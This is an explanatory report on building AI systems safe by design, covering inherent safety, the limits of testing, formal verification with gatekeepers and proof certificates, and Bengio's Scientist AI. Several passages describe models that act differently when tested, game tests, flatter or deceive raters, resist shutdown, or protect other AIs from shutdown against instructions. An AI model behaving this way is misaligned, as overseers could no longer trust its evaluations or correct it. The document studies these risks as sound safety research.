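# Safety by design for AI systems: what it would mean to build systems that are safe from the start, and why it is hard to incentivise

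## What does it mean for an AI system to be safe by design?

Safety by design means making a system less dangerous through how it is built, rather than through tests, filters and corrections added afterwards. Chemical engineers first developed the idea for plants that handle explosive and poisonous materials. In artificial intelligence (AI), it covers proposals as different as keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data and building systems with a mathematical proof about their behaviour. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly train a powerful model first, then search it for faults and correct what they find.

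### Removing a hazard or guarding against it

A plant that uses a flammable solvent can install sprinklers or switch to a solvent that does not burn. Switching removes the hazard, while sprinklers may fail to come on. Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, made removing hazards, rather than controlling them, a rule of design in a 1977 lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", as the process-safety engineer Dennis Hendershot recounts in the magazine CEP (2012).

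The usual procedure, as Kletz explained in *Inherently Safer Plants*, was to identify a plant's hazards and then add protective equipment to control them. Kletz wanted designers to ask earlier whether the plant could use less of the dangerous material, use a safer material, use the same one in a milder form, or do without the operation. Two disasters supported his argument. At Flixborough in England, in 1974, a leak caused one of the worst vapour cloud explosions on record. The plant held a huge stock of hot liquid under pressure only because its process was inefficient and most of the raw material had to pass through it repeatedly. Ten years later, the poison that escaped at Bhopal in India was an intermediate product that was convenient, but not necessary, to store. Many companies then cut their stocks drastically.

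Kletz defined inherent safety strictly. He classed fire insulation as passive protection because, although it works without anyone switching it on, it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. He also admitted that progress had been slow. One compact distillation machine could halve the cost of the equipment it replaced, but hardly anyone bought it. Project managers would not risk a delay for a saving that was small relative to the whole budget, and companies that had reorganised around separate businesses often had no central department to pay for a trial.

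The principle has limits that matter for AI. Hendershot points out in CEP that a process can only be inherently safer with respect to a particular hazard, and that a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. Some hazards cannot be removed because they come from the same property that makes the product useful. Petrol, for example, has to burn to work as fuel. Many capabilities of general-purpose AI are also hazardous for the same reason they are useful, such as the ability to find flaws in a program, which a model can use to repair them or to exploit them.

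### Four strategies, and what they become in machine learning

Removing the hazard is one of several ways engineers make a system safe. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety literature into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, later applied these four categories to machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

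Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, began with a complaint about what training optimises. Standard training looks for the model $h$ with the lowest average error over $m$ examples,

$$R^{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the right answer and $L$ a penalty for the gap between that answer and the model's. The average covers only situations that appear among the examples, and $L$ usually measures the size of an error and not the harm it does to anyone. Varshney therefore defined safety as the reduction of two things: risk, which is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, which is the possibility of harm in situations whose probabilities nobody knows.

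Varshney's example of inherently safe design is an airship without hydrogen. In a trained model, the equivalent of hydrogen is a pattern that happens to hold in the training data but fails elsewhere. Designers can exclude such patterns by using models that people can interpret and by leaving out inputs with no causal link to the outcome. This may lower measured accuracy, but he thought the loss was worth accepting where errors hurt people.

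A safety reserve is what engineers provide when they build a bridge for twice its expected load. In machine learning, let $\theta$ stand for whatever the designer does not know, such as how real use will differ from the training data. The designer then picks the model that minimises

$$\max_{\theta}\,\big(R(h,\theta) - R^{*}(\theta)\big),$$

the largest amount by which it could fall short of the best model for the true $\theta$. This gives up some average performance to limit the worst case.

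Safe failure means that a system stays safe when something goes wrong, as when an electrical fuse cuts the current or a train stops because the driver lets go of a handle. A model can fail safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person, but its confidence is not always a reliable guide to when it should do so. Confidence is low near the boundary between two answers, but where the training data held no examples, distance from that boundary means very little, and a model can be confident and wrong. Varshney advised always sending rare combinations of features to a person. Finally, procedural safeguards include audits, training, warnings and the publication of code and data so that outsiders can examine them.

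Inherently safe design is the only one of these strategies that removes a hazard. According to *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), engineers treat it as the first step, so they prefer using fireproof materials to keeping flammable ones at a low temperature. But Hansson warns against stopping there. Suppose a shipbuilder presents an "unsinkable" ship, with a calculation showing that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. The Titanic carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its builders trusted the watertight compartments. Similarly, an AI system with a safer underlying design would still need tests and monitors.

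### How developers make current models and judge them safe

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units whose joint behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the network a vast body of text and other data. The network predicts what comes next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. After trillions of these steps, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else, including dangerous chemistry if the data contained it, without engineers writing in these abilities or choosing them one at a time.

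Developers then post-train the model by showing it examples of wanted behaviour or rewarding it for such behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Researchers first developed this method for safety, and it also made models more helpful to customers, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Further rounds of training reward success at tasks and turn the model into an agent, a system that plans and acts towards goals as well as answering questions. Finally, developers put filters around the finished product. All of these steps come after the network has learned whatever pretraining taught it.

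To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, developers rely heavily on looking for dangerous behaviour and not finding it. Testers ask the model for instructions for weapons, try to talk it out of its refusals, or give it a simulated job in which it could cheat. Delaney and colleagues consider this a problematic way to establish safety, for two reasons.

One problem with testing is coverage. Tests sample a tiny part of the inputs a model will receive once the public uses it, so a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. If a model fails dangerously with probability $p$ in each conversation, the probability that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. For 10,000 tests, that probability is above 5 per cent for any $p$ below about 3 in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, a failure rate just under that limit would produce almost 3,000 failures daily. This calculation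 also overstates what the tests show, because it assumes that testers draw their questions from the same mix as users, including users who are trying to cause harm.

Other industries also test products and then release them, but the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are harder to meet for AI. According to *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), these assumptions are that a human operator can take over, the system behaves regularly enough to test, the setting is well defined, and the specification is complete in advance. The paper covers machines such as self-driving cars, which operate in surroundings that no one can fully specify. A general-purpose model that anyone can ask anything is even further from meeting these assumptions.

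The other reason is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Delaney and colleagues compare this possibility to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars polluted less during official tests than in ordinary driving. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed them all. Similarly, more and better tests can reduce gaps in coverage, but they would not catch an AI model that behaved well in order to pass evaluation and differently after release, so long as it could tell the tests from real use. Volkswagen deceived regulators deliberately, but a neural network could develop this behaviour without anyone intending it, because training that rewards good behaviour under observation does not by itself determine what the model does otherwise. In September 2024 the three researchers described this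 as the more speculative of their two worries, but it gives the stronger reason to seek grounds for safety that do not depend on observing behaviour.

### Three uses of the term

Safety by design in AI can mean quite different things, and a company may do one of them thoroughly while doing nothing about the others.

In online regulation, "safety by design" means a duty to consider safety at every stage of a product's life. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began consulting on the idea in 2018. Under its *Safety by Design* principles, companies should anticipate harms rather than retrofit safeguards after an incident, an approach the regulator compares to seat belts. The recommended steps include making named staff accountable for users' safety, making the strictest privacy settings the default, and giving users easy ways to report abuse.

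The same sense underlies a set of commitments on child sexual abuse that Thorn and All Tech Is Human drew up for generative AI. Thorn (2024) reported that ten companies signed in April 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to keep abuse material out of training data, stress-test models during development, assess models before hosting them, and later remove harmful tools from their platforms. After the first year, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the companies reported that they had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and filtered several training datasets. Thorn did not verify the figures. By Kletz's standard, the blocking is protective equipment and only the filtering removes any of the hazard. Even the filtering is incomplete, because a model that has learned from innocent pictures of children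 and from adult sexual material may combine the two and produce abuse images without having seen any.

Machine-learning researchers more often use the phrase for design choices within today's training methods. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, urges researchers to make safety a "first-class design objective" alongside accuracy. It discusses whether safety should be a term in the training objective, a constraint or a choice of architecture. Suppose $E$ is a model's error and $D$ is some measure of its dangerous behaviour. Training that minimises $E + \lambda D$ can accept more danger if accuracy improves enough, and the designer sets how much is enough by choosing $\lambda$. Training that minimises $E$ subject to $D \leq \epsilon$ does not allow $D$ to exceed $\epsilon$, however much accuracy would improve. Both methods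 measure $D$ on a set of examples, so both can miss dangerous behaviour that the examples don't cover. An architecture that lacked the means to behave dangerously would avoid this problem, but it is much harder to say what such an architecture would be for a general-purpose model.

Delaney and colleagues use the term only for new kinds of AI that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that all the leading models use. Either there would be stronger theoretical reasons to expect such a system to be safe, or its safety would be easier to check. They include systems with formal proofs that risk stays below a threshold, attempts to make concepts such as agency rigorous, and AI modelled closely on the human brain. This narrow category accounted for very little of the research they found at leading companies.

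This report covers all three uses. The sections on mathematical guarantees, honest prediction and other foundations cover new kinds of AI. The sections on what models learn in training and on models that people can read cover choices within the present method. The discussion of what governments can require returns to the duty to consider safety throughout a product's life. Most of the discussion of developers' research, their incentives and outside funding concerns the two technical uses.

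### Does safety belong to the model at all?

Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on the model, as the technical versions of safety by design do. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which studies accidents in machinery that software controls. In this field, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to an accident when the worst conditions around it occur. The system includes operators, instructions, management and law as well as the software. Dobbe therefore argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that no choice about the model alone can make it safe.

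Dobbe's cases show that a model-centred view leaves out how people use a model and how the system around it is designed. Engineers may correct a crime-prediction model for bias, but if police use it to send still more patrols to districts they already over-police, the resulting arrests become the next round of training data and the bias comes back. In 2016 a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the car's vision could not identify a lorry crossing its path. They also found that the design of the automation let the driver stop paying attention for long stretches, which correcting the vision would not have fixed.

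*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a later policy brief, presses this point against AI developers, arguing that reliability and safety are separate properties. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority, while aviation can be safe with imperfect weather forecasts because pilots have fresh measurements and are trained for surprises. Dobbe argues that engineers should start with the setting, work out what safety requires there, and derive the requirements for each component from that. A general-purpose model has no particular setting to start from, so Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from misuse, and compares a model that no one can misuse to a computer that no one can use for bad things. For example, an email asking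 a customer to log in is honest or fraudulent depending on where the link leads, and the model that drafts it may not have that information.

A defender of safety by design can accept much of this and still hold the main position, because system safety also puts removing hazards first. Leveson's lecture notes, *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (2006), rank eliminating hazards from the design above controlling them. The methods for eliminating them are substitution and simplification, much as in Kletz. Dobbe's own recommendation to use simpler models instead of general-purpose ones in many safety-critical settings is a design choice of this kind.

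Some dangers also stay with a model when it is used in a new setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls these "upstream" concerns, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make a bomb, and contrasts them with the "downstream" safety of, say, a car on a given road. The essay *AI safety is sometimes a model property* makes a similar distinction in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that some measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that a blanket rule against either does not help. The case for acting on the model is clearest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot control the systems other people build around such a model, and those people can leave out every filter and monitor. It is harder for them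 to teach the model something it never learned than to remove a filter.

Defenders of safety by design have to stop calling systems "safe" without qualification. Chemical engineers long ago began saying "inherently safer" and naming the hazard they meant. For AI, a claim about harm in the world must also include some account of the world. Proposals for mathematical guarantees therefore require an explicit model of the system's surroundings, and any proof holds only as far as that model is accurate.

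## Can an AI system come with a mathematical guarantee of safety?

Computer scientists can already prove that some programs are correct, using a method called formal verification. They write down exactly what a program should do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to hold powerful AI systems to a similar standard. Developers would deploy a system only if they had checkable evidence that its risk stays below a stated limit.

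The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

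### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. Without one, a proof can only cover the relation between inputs and outputs, for example that a chatbot never prints a certain word. Formally, a world model takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some probabilities are unknown. For example, a model of a household robot's surroundings might list all the movements a person in the room could make next without assigning probabilities to them, and the robot's plan would then have to be safe for every one.

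The safety specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a system and a world model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. Unlike a reward for producing as much of something as possible, this number has a maximum, so a system can satisfy the specification completely and gain nothing by going further.

The verifier is a procedure that calculates this number or proves a limit on it. If the result falls within a range people agreed on beforehand, the system may run.

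Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Weakest versions | Intermediate versions | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited | No model at all, because the proof holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | None, or the intuitions of a panel of judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | A complete statement of everything people want |
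| Verifier (levels 0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for failures that would eventually cover every input | A proof that limits the probability of failure and is short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where the procedure can at least quantify how much remains unchecked after a finite time. The levels needed for the other two parts can depend on the task. One system can also mix levels, with an exact model of its own sensors and a much less precise model of the people around it.

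The paper's examples vary widely in difficulty. One is translating a program from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw, and the world model covers only the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Programmers have already solved simple cases of this problem. Another example is an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems, but nobody has a climate model good enough for that.

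### A gatekeeper between the AI and the world

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a British research programme that has since changed course, turns the framework into a procedure for running an AI system. Dalrymple calls the central component a "gatekeeper". Experts and AI tools first write the world model and specification together, and people audit both. The AI then proposes an action or a controller, along with a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. If the certificate is valid, the proposal goes ahead. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, which performs the task less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

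The backup is necessary because refusing to act can also be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car loses its controller at speed. The plan also includes a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm when they diverge. A certificate can cover a limited period, so that the proof has to cover less of the future. When that period ends, the system needs a new certificate or moves to a safe state.

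In this arrangement, the AI that makes the proposals can remain a black box, because permission depends on the certificate and not on anyone's view of the AI's motives. By Kletz's strict standard for chemical plants, the gatekeeper is a guard, because the hazardous component is still there. The arrangement counts as safety by design in the sense that the AI can act on the world only through the gatekeeper, which is true only if the builders have found and closed every other route.

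A year before the framework, Tegmark and Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI more intelligent than people, because even the most capable system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. If no proof of safety exists, they expect a hostile AI to find and exploit a weakness. They therefore propose chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets agreed rules, and they would apply the same condition to drones and machines that manufacture DNA. Both men also co-authored the more cautious 2024 paper, which recommends a portfolio of methods and allows that there may be other routes to a guarantee.

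### What a proof covers

A small example shows how such a guarantee works. Let $x$ be the temperature of a tank, measured in degrees above or below its target. Every minute a controller removes a tenth of the deviation, and some disturbance $w$ pushes the temperature up or down by at most half a degree:

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.5.$$

The specification is that the temperature must stay within 10 degrees of the target. A tester could run the tank for a month and record the largest deviation, but a longer run might produce a larger one. A proof instead looks for a range that the temperature cannot leave. Suppose $|x| \le 5$. The largest deviation possible a minute later is

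$$0.9 \cdot 5 + 0.5 = 5,$$

so the temperature is still within the range, and by the same argument it will be there after the next minute and every minute after that. A tank that starts within 5 degrees of its target will never reach 10, whatever order the disturbances come in. One line of arithmetic has covered infinitely many possible runs.

Now suppose that a valve sticks and the real disturbance can reach 1.5 degrees. If $W$ is the largest disturbance, the temperature cannot leave the range $|x| \le c$ when $0.9c + W \le c$, so $c$ must be at least $10W$. For $W = 0.5$ this gives the bound of 5. For $W = 1.5$ the bound is 15, well outside the limit. A tank that starts at 5 degrees and receives the full 1.5-degree disturbance in the same direction every minute goes to 6, then 6.9, then 7.71, and passes 10 in the seventh minute. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a tank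 whose disturbances never exceed half a degree, which is no longer true of the real tank.

The specification holds for any $W$ up to 1, so this design would have met it even with disturbances twice as large as its designer expected. A more cautious designer who assumed a $W$ of 1.5 could not have certified this controller and would have needed a stronger one. A controller that removes a fifth of the deviation each minute would be enough, since its bound is $5W$, or 7.5 degrees when $W$ is 1.5.

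According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not describe. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending verification down to the chips and sensors, with physical evidence that each component meets its specification. The model would then cover more of the world, but it would still leave some things out, and an attacker will look for them.

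If designers can estimate how often a model is wrong, they can include that error rate in the guarantee. If the model fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. When $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. A 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps would require a model that is wrong no more than about once in 100,000 steps, and somebody would have to justify that figure with evidence from outside the proof.

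### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking a proof takes one pass through the list, but finding one requires choosing the steps. If a proof has fifty steps and there are ten plausible options for each, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences. People and programs that prove theorems therefore rely on good judgement about which steps to try.

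Because checking is so much easier than searching, different parties can do the two jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to inspect. An untrusted AI can then do the searching, and the checker rejects the result if the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat. In the tank example, the number 5 is the certificate, and it doesn't matter who supplied it, because anyone can confirm that $0.9 \cdot 5 + 0.5$ does not exceed 5.

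For more complicated machines, a function called a barrier certificate serves the same purpose as the number 5. It assigns a value $B$ to every state of the system, below a threshold wherever the system starts and above it wherever the system is unsafe. If $B$ is below the threshold now, it must still be below it at the next step, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. For the tank, $B$ is the size of the deviation, $|x|$, and the threshold is 5.

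Nobody can write such a function by hand for a drone or a power grid that a neural network controls, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual method. A learner trains the controller and the certificate together, and a verifier then searches for a state in which the certificate violates the conditions it must meet. Any such state is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no violations or time runs out. If verification succeeds, the result is an ordinary proof about a system too complicated for anyone to analyse directly.

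Checking a neural certificate is much harder than checking a written proof, though, because the certificate's rules have to hold in every state. One simple test is to lay a grid over all the states and check each point. If ten points are enough for one dimension, two dimensions need a hundred, and ten need ten billion. Henzinger and colleagues avoid most of this work by checking while the system runs. Their monitor calculates the region the system could reach in the next moments and verifies the certificate only there, early enough for a backup to take over if the check fails. They tried it on a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft. However, the operator learns of a faulty certificate only once the system is running. The method also still depends on a model, which has to give a trustworthy estimate of where the system could go next.

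*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, November 2026) gives a way to certify much larger systems in advance, provided they are monotone. In a monotone system, raising any part of the present state or any input never lowers any part of the next state. For instance, more cars entering a road network do not lead to fewer cars on any of its roads. If only high values are dangerous, it is enough to check the worst corners of each region. The tank is monotone, which is why a single calculation with $x$ and $w$ at their largest was enough to check the upper limit.

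Alavi and colleagues used simulators to certify a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, where competing methods ran out of memory or never finished. Under mild conditions, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially. They also point out that any dynamical system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the method may apply more widely than its main assumption suggests. But the guarantee applies to the simulator, and someone has to know beforehand that the system is monotone. It is hard to see what ordering would make conversations between a language model and its users monotone.

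### Can anyone model people and biology well enough?

The most detailed criticism of these proposals came from Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He began with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect verification of the code would leave about four fifths of the risk.

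Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson considered a proposed DNA synthesis machine that would come with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argued that predicting exactly what an unknown virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its initial state, and when researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result filled 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise said that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

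A reader of Dickson's essay was partly right to object that it attacks a proposal nobody made. The 2024 paper describes machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires no simulated bodies. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof could show that it never skips the comparison. But the same paper also proposes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. The narrower version looks feasible, but it gives no protection against pathogens that are not on the list, and new pathogens are what people fear from an AI that is good at biology.

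Another dispute is whether known physics can support a proof of safety. Ben Goertzel, in a passage that appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubted that a proof based on today's physics would still mean anything after physicists next revised their theories. Steve Omohundro rejected this kind of worry in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that the known laws already describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits that rest on them. A critic in the same discussion replied that engineers build those models from measurements rather than deriving them from the basic laws, use different approximations for each application, and add large margins for whatever they have left out. The critic's point matters more for safety, because even a complete set of laws would not be enough.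 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that no one can deduce from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous to humans, because the answer depends on what human cells are like.

Proponents argue more generally that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs visible, so a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them. Proponents also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity must predict the world accurately, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could be inside the AI, in a form that no person can audit.

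Nobody can predict people's behaviour in detail, so the framework suggests allowing for every plausible reaction. This works when the reactions are limited, as with a pedestrian, who may step in any direction but no faster than running speed. It works badly for a chatbot, because a reader may post an answer online, put it in a speech or send it to a stranger. If the model allows for everything a reader might do with information, hardly any useful answer will pass.

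### Can anyone write down what counts as harm?

An appendix to the 2024 paper defines an event as harming someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a stated default and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. Under this definition, an assistant that does not mention an investment that would have made its user rich does no harm, because the user is no worse off than by default. An assistant does cause harm if it delays the user's medicine and the user falls ill as a result. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the default, which the definition takes as given. The paper describes applying the definition in a realistic world model as a challenge, "to put it mildly".

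Designers often use a measurable stand-in for what they care about. A stand-in that matches people's judgement in ordinary cases can stop matching it once a capable system starts optimising for the stand-in. This can happen even in software, where everything else is exact. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof that the program meets the specification will be valid.

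Specifications are easiest to write when they concern what a program itself does. A commenter on Dickson's essay, who otherwise favours programs that carry proofs, pointed out this limit. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that no attacker can make it depart from its intended behaviour. Proving that the program is no threat to anything else is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To exclude this, the specification would have to describe every way in which every other system can go wrong.

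In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that he had a narrower aim, which was to make software, hardware and cryptography safe against attack by AI. Each system would be designed from the beginning so that a proof is possible. This avoids the worst of the specification problem, because designers know what a system such as a lock is for, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI itself will behave well. Another participant pointed out that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem during the transition.

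Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on such guarantees are theoretical as well as practical. One result is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Guarantees may still be possible, because answers to NP-complete problems can be easy to check once found, and designers can choose systems that avoid the hard cases. A specification that leaves out something people care about is a more serious problem, since no amount of computing will reveal the omission.

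### Are large networks beyond proof?

It is hard to prove things about the networks behind leading AI models. In one common type, each unit either passes on its signal or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, but a network with $N$ units has up to $2^N$ patterns. With 300 units, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many patterns never occur, and good tools exploit this, but leading models have vastly more than 300 units.

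In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence that developers could offer regulators and found few formal guarantees for the most advanced systems. Most research on such guarantees concerned "certified robustness", a proof that a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. This is useful for a camera that must recognise a stop sign despite a smudge, but it does not show that the output is harmless.

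Tegmark and Omohundro accept this point and expect that powerful AI systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". Networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would then rewrite these as ordinary code that a verifier can handle. No one has done this for anything like the full abilities of a language model. The gatekeeper checks a proposed action instead, so it doesn't need to examine the network. The 2024 paper defends this choice by comparison with chess, where the rules are much simpler than any program that plays well. Similarly, a model of the world may be easier to understand than a skilled system that acts in it. This deals with the size of the network, but the guarantee then depends on a good world model, and nobody has one for biology or human behaviour.

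### What AI-written proofs have changed

The other obstacle used to be labour. People have proved an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, correct. In a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by professional testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. But Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort of proving seL4 correct as "gargantuan", and few organisations could repeat it for ordinary software.

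AI has made proofs much easier to find. In 2020 an OpenAI model proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection, and two years later a model from Meta proved 82.6 per cent. In November 2025 *Nature* published a paper on a system that wrote machine-checkable proofs at the level of the mathematical olympiad, and AI systems have since gone well beyond that. These advances are in theorem proving, the one area where Dickson expected AI to help. He had argued that other major AI support would arrive only with superintelligence, when it would be too late.

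The new abilities can also improve how developers train AI to write software. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, proposes rewarding models for code that comes with a proof that a small trusted checker accepts. This is harder to cheat because the proof must cover all cases, not only those tested. The model could still exploit a careless specification, as the sorting program does, so people would have to examine specifications more closely. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

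AI is also writing unverified code faster. In *Safeguarded AI*, a rewritten plan for the same British programme from May 2026, Nora Ammann cites a test in which a model rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program on its own, which would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. She argues that the ability to check software has not kept up with the ability to produce it, and that AI-written proofs could close the gap. The plan starts with cybersecurity, where DARPA's project showed that the method works and where AI has made attacks cheaper. Cybersecurity also suits the method because a program's surroundings are largely other programs, which people can describe exactly.

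Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software but said that it is not a substitute for making AI safe, and that using it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. It is still not a substitute, because a verified firewall makes it harder for a misaligned AI to do damage but does not change the AI's aims. For power grids and hospitals, someone must still model the physical process, and better theorem proving helps with that only indirectly. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants tools that help people find what these leave out. For fields where causes are uncertain, such as climate science and epidemiology, the plan suggests that it may be necessary to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct.

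Dickson's last objection also still stands. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA machine cannot easily check that the machine delivered matches the proof and has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A chatbot's user has no machine to inspect, because the chatbot runs on a company's servers. Dickson concluded that guarantees would need continuous physical inspection, with access to hardware and source code that AI companies are unlikely to grant. Ammann also lists this as an open question and looks to cryptographic methods that could tie a proof to a particular system without revealing its secrets. Such methods exist, but nobody has yet adapted them to systems of this size.

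## Can an AI be built to predict honestly without goals of its own?

Dalrymple's proposed gatekeeper would leave the AI behind it a black box, with whatever aims it has. LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, wants to build a powerful AI that has no aims. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true. A weather model forecasts rain without preferring rain or sunshine, and LawZero hopes Scientist AI will answer any question people can put into words with the same lack of preference.

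### How training can produce aims that nobody chose

LawZero's proposal is based on a diagnosis of current training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text by people who had goals of their own, such as persuading a reader or protecting themselves, and Bengio thinks the model picks up these goals too. Developers then add reinforcement learning. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio divides it into three kinds: rewards for private reasoning that reaches a correct answer, rewards for completing tasks with tools, and rewards for behaviour that human raters approve of.

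Human approval is a vague training target. Raters often prefer a flattering answer to a true one, so training can produce unintended flattery, and a deception that fools the rater gets the same reward as honest work. A model trained on tasks may instead learn to pursue what researchers call instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings, because these help with almost any task. If it is good at finding ways to succeed, it may resist shutdown even though nobody rewarded it for surviving.

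In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that he worries about both stages of training. He pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He suspects that the models learned this by imitating people, who protect their own kind, since it is hard to see how it would help a model earn rewards. This is plausible but uncertain, because advanced models go through both kinds of training and researchers cannot tell from the behaviour which one produced it. Bengio also said that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the current approach will fail. He wants an alternative because he considers even a 1 per cent chance of disaster unacceptable, and because a failed correction can look like a success when models recognise that they are being tested.

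### From a plan to a mathematical argument

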